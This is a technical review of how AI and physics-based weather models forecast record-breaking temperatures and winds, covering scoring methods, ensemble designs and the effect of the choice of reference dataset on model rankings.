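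A real forecaster would have to fit the conversion to earlier years. The conversion uses only temperatures from the data it was fitted to, so it would give any higher temperature no chance. If the old record is 40.0 °C and the temperature reaches 41.5 °C, every model gets the same score of 1.5 °C. Biegert and colleagues explain this limit. They also fitted the conversion to Pangu-Weather and HRES forecasts from 2018–2019 and tested it on 2020. The ranking stayed largely the same for the 1st and 99th percentiles, but the scores fell further short of their potential at more extreme thresholds, especially at short lead times. The potential score therefore measures whether the forecasts contain information about records. A forecaster would still have to extrapolate to turn that information into temperatures.

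The other weakness is that the conversion somewhat favors averages over single simulations. In the simple model, the potential score is 0.89 °C for the average and 1.23 °C for the equally informed simulation, because no conversion of a single number can remove the random part $e'$. GraphCast could thus beat HRES without containing more information than the physics-based ensemble. HRES's disadvantage may be small at short lead times. Gneiting and colleagues found that its potential score was close to the actual score of the IFS ensemble, slightly better at one day and worse at seven and ten days.

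*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) gives the most useful comparison, partly because Zhang wrote it with Biegert, Allen and Lerch. It compares HRES with Aurora and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on records from 2022, a year after GraphCast's training data end. All the models start from the same analyses, which also serve as the reference.

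The models' ranking depended on the score. When only observed records were scored, HRES had the smallest errors for cold and wind, but Aurora had smaller errors than HRES for heat worldwide at every lead time. With the potential score for records, HRES was best for cold and wind at short lead times, while Aurora and GraphCast were generally best otherwise. With a squared error that covers all days but counts only values beyond the record, HRES did worst at longer lead times. False alarms made up 60% of its error for heat, 72% for cold and 79% for wind, whereas the AI models' errors came mostly from records they failed to forecast.

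The researchers also split the scores into miscalibration, which recalibration can remove, and discrimination, the ability to tell record days from other days. Most of the differences in ranking came from miscalibration, as the averaging explanation predicts. But HRES's one-day forecasts discriminated best for cold and wind records. Averaging can't explain this, because a single simulation should discriminate worse than an equally informed average. For those records, HRES either started with better information, benefited from being scored against its own analysis, or handled unfamiliar weather better than the AI models.

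## Whether AI ensembles can forecast records

Comparing two ensembles avoids the mismatch between GraphCast's averages and HRES's single simulations, because both ensembles forecast a whole distribution. Wessel et al. and Van Velthoven et al. made this comparison for 2022, a year that none of the AI ensembles they used had trained on. In the main results of both studies, the AI ensembles forecast temperature records over land better than the IFS ensemble did. The Geneva–KIT team had expected otherwise. Part of the AI ensembles' lead comes from faults in the IFS ensemble.

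### How GenCast and WeatherNext 2 make an ensemble

An AI ensemble needs a source of randomness that produces realistic weather. Adding a separate random number to the temperature in each grid cell would create a speckled map unlike any real atmosphere.

GenCast uses diffusion, a method best known from image generators. In training, the network receives a past state of the atmosphere with random noise added, together with the two states before it, and learns to remove the noise. To make a forecast, it starts from pure noise and turns it, over several passes, into a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead, which then becomes part of the input for the next 12 hours. Each member of the ensemble starts from different noise, so a front might reach London on Tuesday morning in one member and on Tuesday night in another, but it can stay sharp in both.

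WeatherNext 2, Google's later ensemble, needs only one pass for each six-hour step. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. At each step the network draws 32 random numbers, which slightly change the calculations in its layers in the same way across the globe. All the variation in an output of 87 million values must come from these 32 numbers, so the changes in different cells tend to be consistent with each other. The developers also trained four networks separately, because any one of them may have learned something wrong from limited data. Each contributes 16 of the 64 members, according to Google.

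WeatherNext 2 trains on a two-part score like engression's, using two forecasts of the same moment made with different random numbers. The score treats every cell and variable separately, so it doesn't directly reward a realistic map. Alet and colleagues still found that WeatherNext 2 beat GenCast on nearly all scores for whole areas as well as for single cells. They attribute this to the shared random numbers, but acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee it. Some forecasts contain faint honeycomb patterns that follow the network's internal mesh.

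The two October studies tested five AI ensembles between them on 2022:

| Ensemble | Source of the spread | Training data | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | Random changes within four networks | ERA5 to January 2018, then HRES-fc0 for 2016–2021 | 64 |
| WeatherGen (operational GenCast) | Diffusion | ERA5, then HRES-fc0 for 2016–2021 | 56 |
| ArchesWeatherGen | Random detail added to a deterministic forecast | ERA5 to 2019 | 64 |
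| U-Cast | Several networks with random parts switched off | ERA5 to 2019 | 64 |
| GenCast-mini | Diffusion on a coarser 1° grid | ERA5 to 2018 | 32 |

Wessel and colleagues used the first two. Van Velthoven and colleagues used WeatherNext 2 and the last three.

### Scoring a probability forecast

In the earlier example, an August afternoon has a 40% chance of 34 °C, a 40% chance of 38 °C and a 20% chance of 42 °C, and the old record is 40 °C. An ensemble that gives exactly these probabilities can't do any better, although many of its members will turn out wrong. Evaluators therefore need proper scores, with which a forecaster gets the best result on average by stating the true probabilities.

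The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability forecast. If the forecast probability of an event is $p$, and $o$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is $(p-o)^2$, and lower is better. The ensemble gives the record a probability of 0.2, so it scores 0.64 if the record falls and 0.04 if it doesn't.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the same idea to every possible temperature $z$ and adds up the results:

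$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2dz = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a temperature at or below $z$, $y$ is the observed temperature, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. If the afternoon reaches 42 °C, the forecast temperatures differ from that by 4.8 °C on average. Subtracting half the average difference between two draws, 1.6 °C, gives a CRPS of 3.2 °C. For a forecast of a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error.

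The threshold-weighted CRPS keeps only the part of the integral above a threshold, here the old record. The forecast has $F = 0.8$ between 40 and 42 °C, so if the afternoon reaches 42 °C, the score is 0.8² × 2 = 1.28 °C.

| Observed temperature | Brier score for a record | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 °C | 0.04 | 1.6 °C | 0.08 °C |
| 38 °C | 0.04 | 0.8 °C | 0.08 °C |
| 42 °C | 0.64 | 3.2 °C | 1.28 °C |
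| Average, weighted by probability | 0.16 | 1.6 °C | 0.32 °C |

A deterministic forecast of 37.2 °C, the conditional mean, would average 0.20, 2.56 °C and 0.40 °C on the three scores. Exaggeration doesn't pay either. If the true probability is $q$, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. A forecaster who put the chance of a record at 60% would score 0.16 instead of 0.64 on the days when it fell, but the average over all days would double to 0.32.

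Probabilities also let users decide how many false alarms to accept. With a single forecast, they have to accept the model's balance between false alarms and missed records. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* found that HRES missed 47% of heat records over land in 2022, while the AI model Aurora missed 73%. But 65% of the heat records HRES predicted never occurred, compared with 29% for Aurora. A city that can prevent damage for a tenth of what the damage would cost should act whenever an ensemble gives a probability above 10%. It would act on the 20% in the example, whereas a single forecast of 37.2 °C would give it no reason to.

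Both October studies report how much lower an AI ensemble's average score is than the IFS ensemble's. They also correct the scores for ensemble size, so a 64-member ensemble has no automatic advantage over a 50-member one.

### Heat records over land in 2022

Wessel and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen with the IFS ensemble at lead times from 12 hours to five days. All forecasts started from ECMWF analyses, and HRES-fc0 provided the observed temperatures. The old records came from ERA5 for 1979–2017, with a separate record for each grid cell, month and hour of the day.

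Weather services don't usually issue raw ensemble forecasts. They first correct them using past errors, so the researchers also built a corrected version of the IFS ensemble. For each cell and lead time, it replaces the members with a normal distribution whose mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ are

$$\mu = a + b\,m + \text{a seasonal term}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \gamma + \delta s^2$$

where $m$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the raw ensemble. The researchers fitted the constants to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. If the raw ensemble is usually too cool and too narrow at some place, the correction makes it warmer and wider there.

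| | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen | Corrected IFS | Raw IFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in CRPS, all temperatures | 25% | 17% | 14% | – |
| Improvement in Brier score, 90th percentile | 23% | 16% | 11% | – |
| Improvement in Brier score, records | 24% | 21% | 14% | – |
| Records expected per 100 that occurred | 103 | about 105 | 139 | 68 |
| Records above every member | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |

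The improvements are relative to the raw IFS ensemble at a lead time of 72 hours. The row on expected records compares the sum of the forecast probabilities with the number of records that occurred. The last row gives the range over all lead times.

Between the 90th percentile and the record, WeatherNext 2's lead over the IFS ensemble stayed almost the same, and WeatherGen's grew. Both leads should have shrunk if AI ensembles had special trouble with temperatures beyond the old record. But the comparison also depends on the IFS ensemble, which increasingly underestimated the frequency of extremes as the threshold approached the record.

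The calibration figures are better evidence because they don't depend on a comparison with another model. The two AI ensembles' probabilities implied slightly more records than occurred, whereas an ensemble with a ceiling near the old record would have given records too little probability. The ensembles were also reliable about intensity. When a record fell, the observed temperatures were spread about as they should be across the part of each forecast beyond the old record.

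The most striking figures, those for records above every member, need more caution because they cover only cases in which a record occurred. An ensemble can improve them just by spreading its members more widely. The corrected IFS ensemble completely missed as few records as WeatherNext 2, but its probabilities implied 39% too many records. A larger ensemble is also less likely to miss a record by chance. If each member had an independent 2% chance of reaching some temperature, all 50 members of one ensemble would miss it 36% of the time, and all 64 members of another 27% of the time. The large difference between the raw and corrected IFS ensembles still shows that a simple statistical correction can eliminate most of these complete misses.

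The corrected ensemble is also a fairer comparison for the AI ensembles, because their training on HRES-fc0 already adapts them to the data used for scoring. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was about 12% better than the corrected ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was about 8% better. WeatherNext 2's lead was roughly half its lead over the raw ensemble. Weather services use more elaborate corrections than this one, so the AI ensembles' lead over the forecasts those services issue could be smaller still.

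The advantage varied with lead time, time of day and region. For values above the 99th percentile, it fell from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days. At 72 hours it was night over most of the world's land, so many of the records behind the 24% figure were unusually warm nights. The AI ensembles had a larger advantage at lead times that fell during the day. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 31–32% in Asia but only by 9–12% in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes. In those two regions, WeatherGen hardly improved on the raw IFS ensemble.

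Statistical tests favoured the AI ensembles over the raw IFS ensemble for every score, threshold and lead time. The tests allow for weather that persists for several days, but all the days tested came from one year.

### The July 2022 heatwave

On 19 July 2022, during the heatwave in which the United Kingdom first reached 40 °C, London, Paris and Brussels all exceeded their 1979–2017 temperature records. Wessel and colleagues show how the forecasts for noon UTC that day developed.

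Four and a half days ahead, all the models gave similar forecasts for London. As the event approached, the IFS ensemble narrowed around temperatures that were too low. In the forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead, even its hottest member was below the observed temperature. The AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

All the models forecast the heat in Paris, though the AI ensembles converged on the observed temperature sooner. In Brussels, the AI ensembles' forecasts were too hot at first but later came into line with the observed temperature, while both versions of the IFS ensemble were too cool at every lead time shown. The observed temperature there broke the old record, so the AI ensembles can't have had a ceiling at that record.

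However, their training data included July 2019, when Paris reached 42.6 °C, about 2 °C more than in July 2022. That makes London the better test of the three.

### Records that may lie within the training range

The same problem affects the whole comparison. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen trained on data up to 2021, but the old records stop in 2017. Some temperatures counted as records in 2022 may therefore be lower than values from 2018–2021 at the same place and in the same month.

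The Gumbel formula for yearly maxima gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose that, because of warming, each year from 2018 onwards counts as $w$ ordinary years. If 2022 beats all 39 years of the old period, the chance that at least one of the four years in between was hotter still is

$$\frac{4w}{39+5w}$$

This is 9% without warming ($w = 1$) and 21% if the climate has warmed by one unit of the distribution's spread ($w = 2.7$). So perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the records were within the local training range. That could make the AI ensembles look somewhat better at forecasting records than they are, but most of the records would still be outside that range.

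Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid the problem by using 1979–2021 as the baseline that new records must beat, so every record in their study is outside the local ERA5 range for the training period of all four AI ensembles. The training data for three of the four end two or three years before the baseline does.

WeatherNext 2 also had a less obvious advantage in both studies, because its developers had chosen a design that worked well on 2022's weather. Alet and colleagues used 2022 as their validation year, testing design choices on it before the final evaluation, and replaced one of the four networks because its forecasts for that year were unstable. The version that made the 2022 forecasts hadn't trained on that year's weather. The advantage probably made little difference to the forecasts of records, which are a tiny part of a year's weather, but testing on a later year would remove the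 doubt.

### Thresholds beyond the old record

A record can fall by a tenth of a degree, which hardly tests extrapolation. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore raised the threshold in steps beyond the old record $r$:

$$u(k) = r + k\,s$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the 43 yearly maxima for that cell and month. If the August record in the Central Valley is 40 °C and $s$ is 1.5 °C, the threshold is 41.5 °C for $k = 1$ and 43 °C for $k = 2$. For cold records, the threshold moves down. The study covers land outside Antarctica on a 1.5° grid, uses ERA5 as the main reference, and considers lead times of two to ten days.

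With the threshold set at the old record, all four AI ensembles had better threshold-weighted scores than the IFS ensemble for heat and cold at every lead time. For heat two days ahead, the improvement was 18–34% at the record and 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it. Ten days ahead, the improvement was much smaller but still grew with the threshold, from 2–10% to 26–46%.

For cold and wind, the improvements two days ahead were:

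| | Cold, at the record | Cold, two standard deviations beyond | Wind, at the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchesWeatherGen | 40.6% | 20.0% | 18.9% |
| U-Cast | 38.3% | 29.1% | 16.1% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 33.7% | 41.5% | 15.7% |
| GenCast-mini | 35.2% | 29.5% | −29.1% |

The advantage for cold shrank in three of the ensembles as the threshold became more extreme, but it remained substantial. At ten days, U-Cast did slightly worse than the IFS ensemble at the most extreme cold threshold.

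Results for wind were more mixed. ArchesWeatherGen beat the IFS ensemble at every threshold and lead time. U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 also beat it, except at high thresholds beyond two days. GenCast-mini did worse than the IFS ensemble throughout. Its coarse grid can't fully explain this, because ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast use an even coarser one.

In two-day forecasts, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast did better than the IFS ensemble on wind records but almost 20% worse on wind in general. The deterministic AI models in the April study showed the opposite pattern, so models that learn from past weather don't inevitably do poorly on records, at least when the reference is ERA5.

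### False alarms and the deepest heat records

The growing advantage for heat is weaker evidence that AI ensembles can extrapolate than it appears, because it rests on few cases. Out of about 4.8 million combinations of cell and time in 2022, only 28 heat cases passed the threshold of two standard deviations, compared with 5,129 when the threshold was the old record itself. Several of those 28 could belong to the same heatwave.

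With so few events, the score depends heavily on how much probability an ensemble gives to extreme heat that doesn't occur. Van Velthoven and colleagues added up these probabilities for the forecasts two days ahead:

| | Heat cases expected per 100 that occurred, two standard deviations beyond the record |
|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | 831 |
| GenCast-mini | 252 |
| U-Cast | 222 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 68 |
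| ArchesWeatherGen | 64 |

The IFS ensemble forecast about eight times too many cases above the threshold. About 98% of U-Cast's improvement came from cases where the temperature stayed below it. The other three AI ensembles did worse than the IFS ensemble on the 28 cases that exceeded the threshold, and their overall improvement came entirely from the rest. The researchers also suspect that part of the advantage for heat arises because the thresholds come from ERA5, whose climate differs from that of the IFS ensemble.

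Wessel and colleagues, by contrast, found that the IFS ensemble predicted too few heat records. They used lower thresholds and HRES-fc0 as the reference, so the two results are compatible, but neither shows how the ensemble behaves in general.

WeatherNext 2's advantage at the old record also comes mostly from cases without a heat record, which account for about 99% of its improvement two days ahead. On the records that did occur, its CRPS was 3.1% worse than the IFS ensemble's (1.345 °C against 1.305 °C). The other three AI ensembles did better than the IFS ensemble on both kinds of case, and just over half of their improvement came from cases without a record.

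Fewer false alarms are a benefit, since people stop responding to warnings that are usually wrong, but they don't show that a model can forecast unprecedented heat. Scores calculated only on observed records can't show this either, because they can favor models that predict records too often. This problem, called the forecaster's dilemma, may partly explain why the IFS ensemble scored slightly better on those records.

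The cold results are better evidence of skill beyond past data. All four AI ensembles had better threshold-weighted scores than the IFS ensemble when scored on only the 203 cold cases at two standard deviations beyond the record. WeatherNext 2 averaged 0.38 °C and the IFS ensemble 0.74 °C. For GenCast-mini, which hadn't trained on any data after 2018, about 86% of the improvement came from cold that occurred. The 203 cases may still come from only a few cold spells. But the results are a notable change from the April study's correlations, in which the deterministic AI models did especially badly on cold compared with HRES.

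### The Geneva–KIT prediction

Zhang and colleagues predicted that AI ensembles would have the same trouble with extrapolation as the deterministic models. The October results count against this prediction for temperature, since WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen didn't underestimate the probability of records.

The most extreme thresholds don't show a consistent limit either. GenCast-mini, which had the oldest training data of the four ensembles, predicted two and a half times as many of the most extreme heat records as occurred, while WeatherNext 2, which had the newest, predicted too few. With only 28 cases these ratios are very uncertain, but they don't follow the pattern that a ceiling set by past data would produce. WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini also overestimated the frequency of extreme wind ten days ahead, by factors of about five and seven at two standard deviations beyond the record.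 These errors are serious, but the extrapolation argument implies that the models should underestimate such extremes, not overestimate them.

The results fit the averaging explanation better. When AI models forecast a distribution instead of a single average, most of their disadvantage on temperature records disappears. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the ensembles also differ from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi in design, size and training data. They were also compared with the coarser IFS ensemble instead of HRES.

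Wessel and colleagues say that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation, but that such limits don't currently make AI forecasts of record heat worse than those of the operational physics-based ensemble. Van Velthoven and colleagues conclude that the failure reported for deterministic models shouldn't be generalised to probabilistic ones. Both conclusions seem right for temperature. For wind, the four AI ensembles differ too much to support a general conclusion.

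In their November review, Messori and colleagues still give physics-based models the advantage on records, but they exclude preprints and so don't consider either October study. They say independent tests of AI ensembles on records are largely lacking. One case they include is the exceptional heatwave in northern China in June 2023, which an AI ensemble called GenEPS forecast better than ECMWF's ensemble, although the averages of both underestimated the heat in the northeast.

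All the AI models in Zhang's October paper with Biegert, Allen and Lerch are deterministic, so it isn't the test of probabilistic models that the Geneva–KIT team described to Dumé. Running the same comparison on later years would be especially useful because it would add records, avoid WeatherNext 2's validation year and let the physics-based side benefit from the IFS ensemble's finer grid. Google provides WeatherNext 2 forecasts from 2022 to the present.

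## How the choice of reference data changes the ranking

A record benchmark uses reference data to set the old record, to decide which events broke it, and to measure the error of each forecast. ERA5 and HRES-fc0 can give different results at each step. Van Velthoven and colleagues recommend that studies name the dataset used for each one.

### One mountain cell in two datasets

The model behind ERA5 has a grid spacing of about 31 km, which flattens valleys, while the model behind HRES-fc0 has a spacing of about 9 km and follows valley floors more closely. (One passage in Wessel and colleagues swaps the two resolutions, but their appendix gives them correctly.) In an invented example, ERA5 puts the ground in an Alpine grid cell at 1,500 m and HRES-fc0 puts it at 1,200 m. Air usually warms by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of descent, so HRES-fc0 would be about 2 °C warmer there on the same afternoon.

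The old record, from ERA5, is 28.0 °C. One hot afternoon, an AI model trained on ERA5 forecasts 27.3 °C and HRES forecasts 29.2 °C:

| | ERA5 | HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature that afternoon | 27.5 °C | 29.5 °C |
| Does it break the old record? | No | Yes, by 1.5 °C |
| Error of the AI forecast | −0.2 °C | −2.2 °C |
| Error of the HRES forecast | +1.7 °C | −0.3 °C |

Measured against HRES-fc0, the AI model seems to have missed a new record, forecasting a value just below the old one as if it had a cap. In ERA5, no record was set, and the model's forecast was nearly perfect. If HRES-fc0 had a history long enough to supply the old record, that record would probably be near 30 °C, and neither dataset would show a new one.

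The two forecasts differ by 1.9 °C, whichever dataset is right. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that, for a fixed set of cases, changing the reference data shifts every model's average error by the same amount. The choice of reference can therefore affect which model looks better without changing how far apart the models are.

### How often the datasets disagree

For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat-record cases over land in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, both measured against old records from ERA5. Only 317,268 cases were in both, about half of ERA5's records and 40% of HRES-fc0's. For the milder 90th-percentile threshold, the shares are 65% and 75%. Many of the mismatched records fall on similar days in nearby cells, so the datasets often contain the same heatwave but differ in where or when it set records.

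HRES-fc0 has many more heat records in mountains and along coasts, where resolution matters most. But the datasets also differ over flat land and sea, because they come from different versions of ECMWF's model. Over tropical land, the monthly maxima in HRES-fc0 are cooler than ERA5's by about one standard deviation of the yearly values. The heatwaves in India and Pakistan in March 2022 and in the Yangtze basin that summer are clear in ERA5 but weak in HRES-fc0. Over tropical oceans, HRES-fc0 is the warmer dataset, and it has heat records in the tropical Atlantic almost every month. An offset like this changes the number of apparent records just as a shift in climate would.

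The grid also affects the record counts. On the 1.5° grid that Van Velthoven and colleagues used, HRES-fc0 had fewer heat records over land in 2022 than ERA5 (3,514 against 5,129) but almost twice as many wind records (5,838 against 2,971). Averaging over larger cells removes much of the mountain and coastal detail, which may be why the order of the heat counts reverses between the two studies, although they also defined records differently.

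### Scoring each model against its own dataset

The Alpine cell shows why Zhang and colleagues had a reasonable case for scoring the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. Against ERA5, HRES would get an error of 1.7 °C there, mostly because its terrain is more realistic. According to *HealDA* (2026), a paper on an AI system that estimates a forecast's starting state, scoring a model against its own analysis is also the World Meteorological Organization's standard for physics-based models.

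The errors then measure distances from different targets, and one target can be easier to match than the other. *HealDA* gives an extreme example in which the forecast and the reference are both just the long-term average, so the score is perfect but the forecast is useless. In its tests, the IFS ensemble and an AI model both scored better against a smoother analysis. This objection doesn't support the April study's critics much, though, because ERA5 is the smoother of the two datasets, so the AI models probably had the easier target.

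A stronger objection is that each dataset can favour the models related to it. Messori and colleagues warn that ERA5 can favour AI models, which are trained to reproduce it, and that the operational analysis can favour HRES, whose forecasts start from it. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Zhang's October paper with Biegert, Allen and Lerch, also calls it unfair to score AI models on the data they trained on.

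The April study's check using HRES-fc0 as the common reference is inconclusive. The operational Pangu-Weather was not fine-tuned on HRES-fc0, so its forecasts reflected ERA5's climate but were scored against HRES-fc0's. The operational GraphCast was fine-tuned on HRES-fc0, but the fine-tuning data included the test year.

### The 2020 benchmark with the references swapped

Van Velthoven and colleagues re-ran the deterministic comparison for 2020 and varied the dataset that selects the records separately from the one that measures the errors. The re-run isn't an exact replication, because they used a 1.5° grid instead of 0.25° and took the old records from 1979–2019 instead of 1979–2017, using only values at 00 and 12 UTC. They also evaluated all models at the same 686 times between January and December.

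These are the typical errors (RMSE) two days ahead, with the records selected from ERA5 throughout:

| Cases and error reference | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All temperatures, ERA5 (°C) | 1.60 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| All temperatures, HRES-fc0 (°C) | 0.96 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| Heat records, ERA5 (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat records, HRES-fc0 (°C) | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
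| Cold records, ERA5 (°C) | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Cold records, HRES-fc0 (°C) | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| Wind records, ERA5 (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind records, HRES-fc0 (m/s) | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

On heat and cold records, all three AI models beat HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES beats all three when scored against HRES-fc0. The April study's method corresponds to scoring HRES against HRES-fc0 and the AI models against ERA5. With that pairing, the re-run gives an error of 0.87 °C for HRES and 1.42–1.48 °C for the AI models on heat records, and HRES also leads for cold and wind. The re-run therefore reproduces the April ranking, which suggests that the coarser grid and later baseline don't reverse it.

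For heat records, nearly all of the reversal comes from the change in HRES's error, which more than doubles when the reference changes from HRES-fc0 to ERA5. The AI models' errors barely change. Over all temperatures, HRES's error rises from 0.96 °C to 1.60 °C. If forecast errors are unrelated to the differences between the datasets, those differences account for nearly two-thirds of HRES's squared error against ERA5. It would be wrong to read that error as poor forecasting, and the comparison should also take into account that the same differences count against the AI models in the HRES-fc0 rows.

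Whether a model forecasts records at the right places and times depends on the reference as well. Van Velthoven and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For two-day forecasts of afternoon heat records, HRES had an F1 score of 0.29 against ERA5, while the AI models scored 0.47–0.48. Against HRES-fc0, HRES scored 0.53 and the AI models 0.38–0.40. The F1 score between the two datasets was only 0.43, so ERA5 agreed better with the AI forecasts, and HRES-fc0 with the HRES forecasts, than the datasets agreed with each other. A benchmark can hardly rank models reliably on these events when its two main reference datasets differ so much on which events are records.

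The ranking still depends on the reference data when cases are selected using the forecasts. Among 1,716 cases where GraphCast and HRES both forecast a heat record, GraphCast had the smaller error when measured against ERA5 (1.07 °C, compared with 1.31 °C for HRES), while HRES had the smaller error when measured against HRES-fc0 (0.90 °C, compared with 1.09 °C for GraphCast).

Wind is the exception, because HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records in all four combinations of references and at two, five and ten days. The choice of dataset therefore can't explain this part of the April result, but the result does depend on selecting cases by their outcome. Where HRES and an AI model both forecast a wind record, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5, and the results against HRES-fc0 were mixed. HRES also forecast wind records much more readily than the AI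 models did. About three-quarters of those it forecast didn't occur in ERA5, and half didn't occur in HRES-fc0. A model that forecasts records readily will tend to be closer when one does occur, so the forecaster's dilemma may account for part of HRES's lead.

### Ensembles do best in the climate they learned

The ensemble results for 2022 have the same weakness. Wessel and colleagues used HRES-fc0 for their headline comparison, and both AI ensembles they tested had been fine-tuned on that dataset. When they used ERA5 instead, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen lost much of their lead over the IFS ensemble. For heat records, the AI ensembles still had better Brier scores at 84 hours, when it is day over most land, but the IFS ensemble did better at 72 hours, when it is night.

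Most of the AI ensembles' deficit came from record-breaking events that appear only in HRES-fc0. The AI ensembles gave these events much higher probabilities than the IFS ensemble did, which counts as a success when forecasts are scored against HRES-fc0 but as a false alarm when they are scored against ERA5. The AI ensembles also lost most of their advantage in the mountains, where they had learned temperature patterns that ERA5 smooths out.

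GenCast trained on ERA5 alone shows the reverse. In 2020 it beat the IFS ensemble on every score for extremes against ERA5, but it did worse than all the other models against HRES-fc0. Van Velthoven and colleagues found much the same in forecasts for 2022. Against HRES-fc0, their three ERA5-trained ensembles had a CRPS 43–61% worse than the IFS ensemble's over all temperatures two days ahead, while WeatherNext 2's was 31% better. The three also generally lost their lead at the old heat record, though most regained it at higher thresholds.

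A simple statistical correction follows the same pattern. When Wessel and colleagues fitted their correction of the IFS ensemble to HRES-fc0 and scored it against ERA5, it did no better overall than the raw ensemble. When they fitted it to ERA5 instead, it beat both operational AI ensembles. The correction has only a few constants for each cell, so it can learn local offsets but not how heatwaves develop. Part of the AI ensembles' advantage over the raw IFS ensemble must therefore come from learning such offsets. Biegert and colleagues avoid much of this problem by recalibrating every model to the reference before scoring it, which may be why their results for deterministic models changed little between the two datasets.

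The reference data may also affect whether an ensemble seems to forecast too few records. Against HRES-fc0, WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied 103 heat records for every 100 that occurred. Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026), in *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, compared it with ERA5's daily maxima on a 1.5° grid, over lead times of one to seven days, and found 37 for every 100. The IFS ensemble's figure was 68 against HRES-fc0 and 109 against ERA5. Since one ensemble's figure fell and the other's rose, a single offset between the datasets can't explain both changes, and the studies also differ in grid and in the definition of a record. Taken alone, 37 would look like good evidence for the cap that Zhang and colleagues proposed, and 103 would look like good evidence against it.

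In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, WeatherNext 2 still had an 11% better Brier score for records than the raw IFS ensemble. In the study by Van Velthoven and colleagues, it also beat the IFS ensemble when both were scored against ERA5 on a 1.5° grid. Its weaker results against ERA5 in the study by Wessel and colleagues were on the finer 0.25° grid, which fits their finding that much of the loss was in mountains.

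Wessel and colleagues consider HRES-fc0 more reliable than ERA5. They also tried a correction that treats disagreement between the two datasets as random misclassification of records. The correction estimates the Brier score that a forecast evaluated against one dataset would have got against the other, and it favoured the AI ensembles whether the estimate was for ERA5 or HRES-fc0. This is weak support, because they had also calculated the score against ERA5 directly, and that score favoured the IFS ensemble at the highest thresholds.

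### Weather stations

The old record, the new record and the forecast error can all be based on measurements from the same weather station's thermometer. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations and compared each station's measurements with the forecast for the nearest land cell within 30 km. They took the old records from each station's measurements for 1979–2017 and required data from at least 20 years.

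| Heat records at stations, 2022 | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score at 72 hours | 10% | 7% |
| Improvement in Brier score at 84 hours | 19% | 16% |

The improvements are relative to the raw IFS ensemble. At 72 hours, they are less than half of the 24% and 21% found when HRES-fc0 was the reference. This is roughly what we would expect if scoring against HRES-fc0 favoured models trained on it, but the AI ensembles were also better at forecasting heat records.

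At stations, 50–52% of records exceeded every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the IFS ensemble. With HRES-fc0 as the reference, no more than 21% of records exceeded every member of the AI ensembles. Differences within a grid cell probably explain part of the increase at stations. None of these raw ensembles is adequate for a local warning without further correction.

This is the best evidence that the operational AI ensembles' lead on heat isn't an artefact of the reference. But both ERA5 and HRES-fc0 use measurements from these stations, so the test isn't fully independent. Messori and colleagues also note that stations are sparse in much of the world. The test covers only heat in one year, and it includes neither the ERA5-trained ensembles nor the deterministic models of the April study.

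AI models don't always do as well when they are scored against station observations. In a California study cited by Messori and colleagues, AI models were only comparable to HRES on wind at stations, and clearly worse than a high-resolution regional physics-based model. Developers have begun to include such tests. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports scores at stations that its developers kept out of training, and *Extreme Weather Bench* evaluates heatwave and freeze forecasts against hourly station temperatures where possible. Zhang and colleagues suggested testing their result against direct observations, but nobody has yet done so for their full set of records.

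### Which results hold against every reference

The table shows which type of model forecast records better when the threshold was the old record. A dash means that none of these studies made the comparison.

| Comparison | ERA5 | HRES-fc0 | Stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic AI models and HRES, heat and cold, 2020 | AI models | HRES | – |
| Deterministic AI models and HRES, wind, 2020 | HRES | HRES | – |
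| WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, heat, 0.25° grid | Varies with time of day | AI ensembles | AI ensembles |
| ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, heat | AI ensembles | Mostly IFS ensemble | – |
| WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen, cold | AI ensembles | AI ensembles | – |
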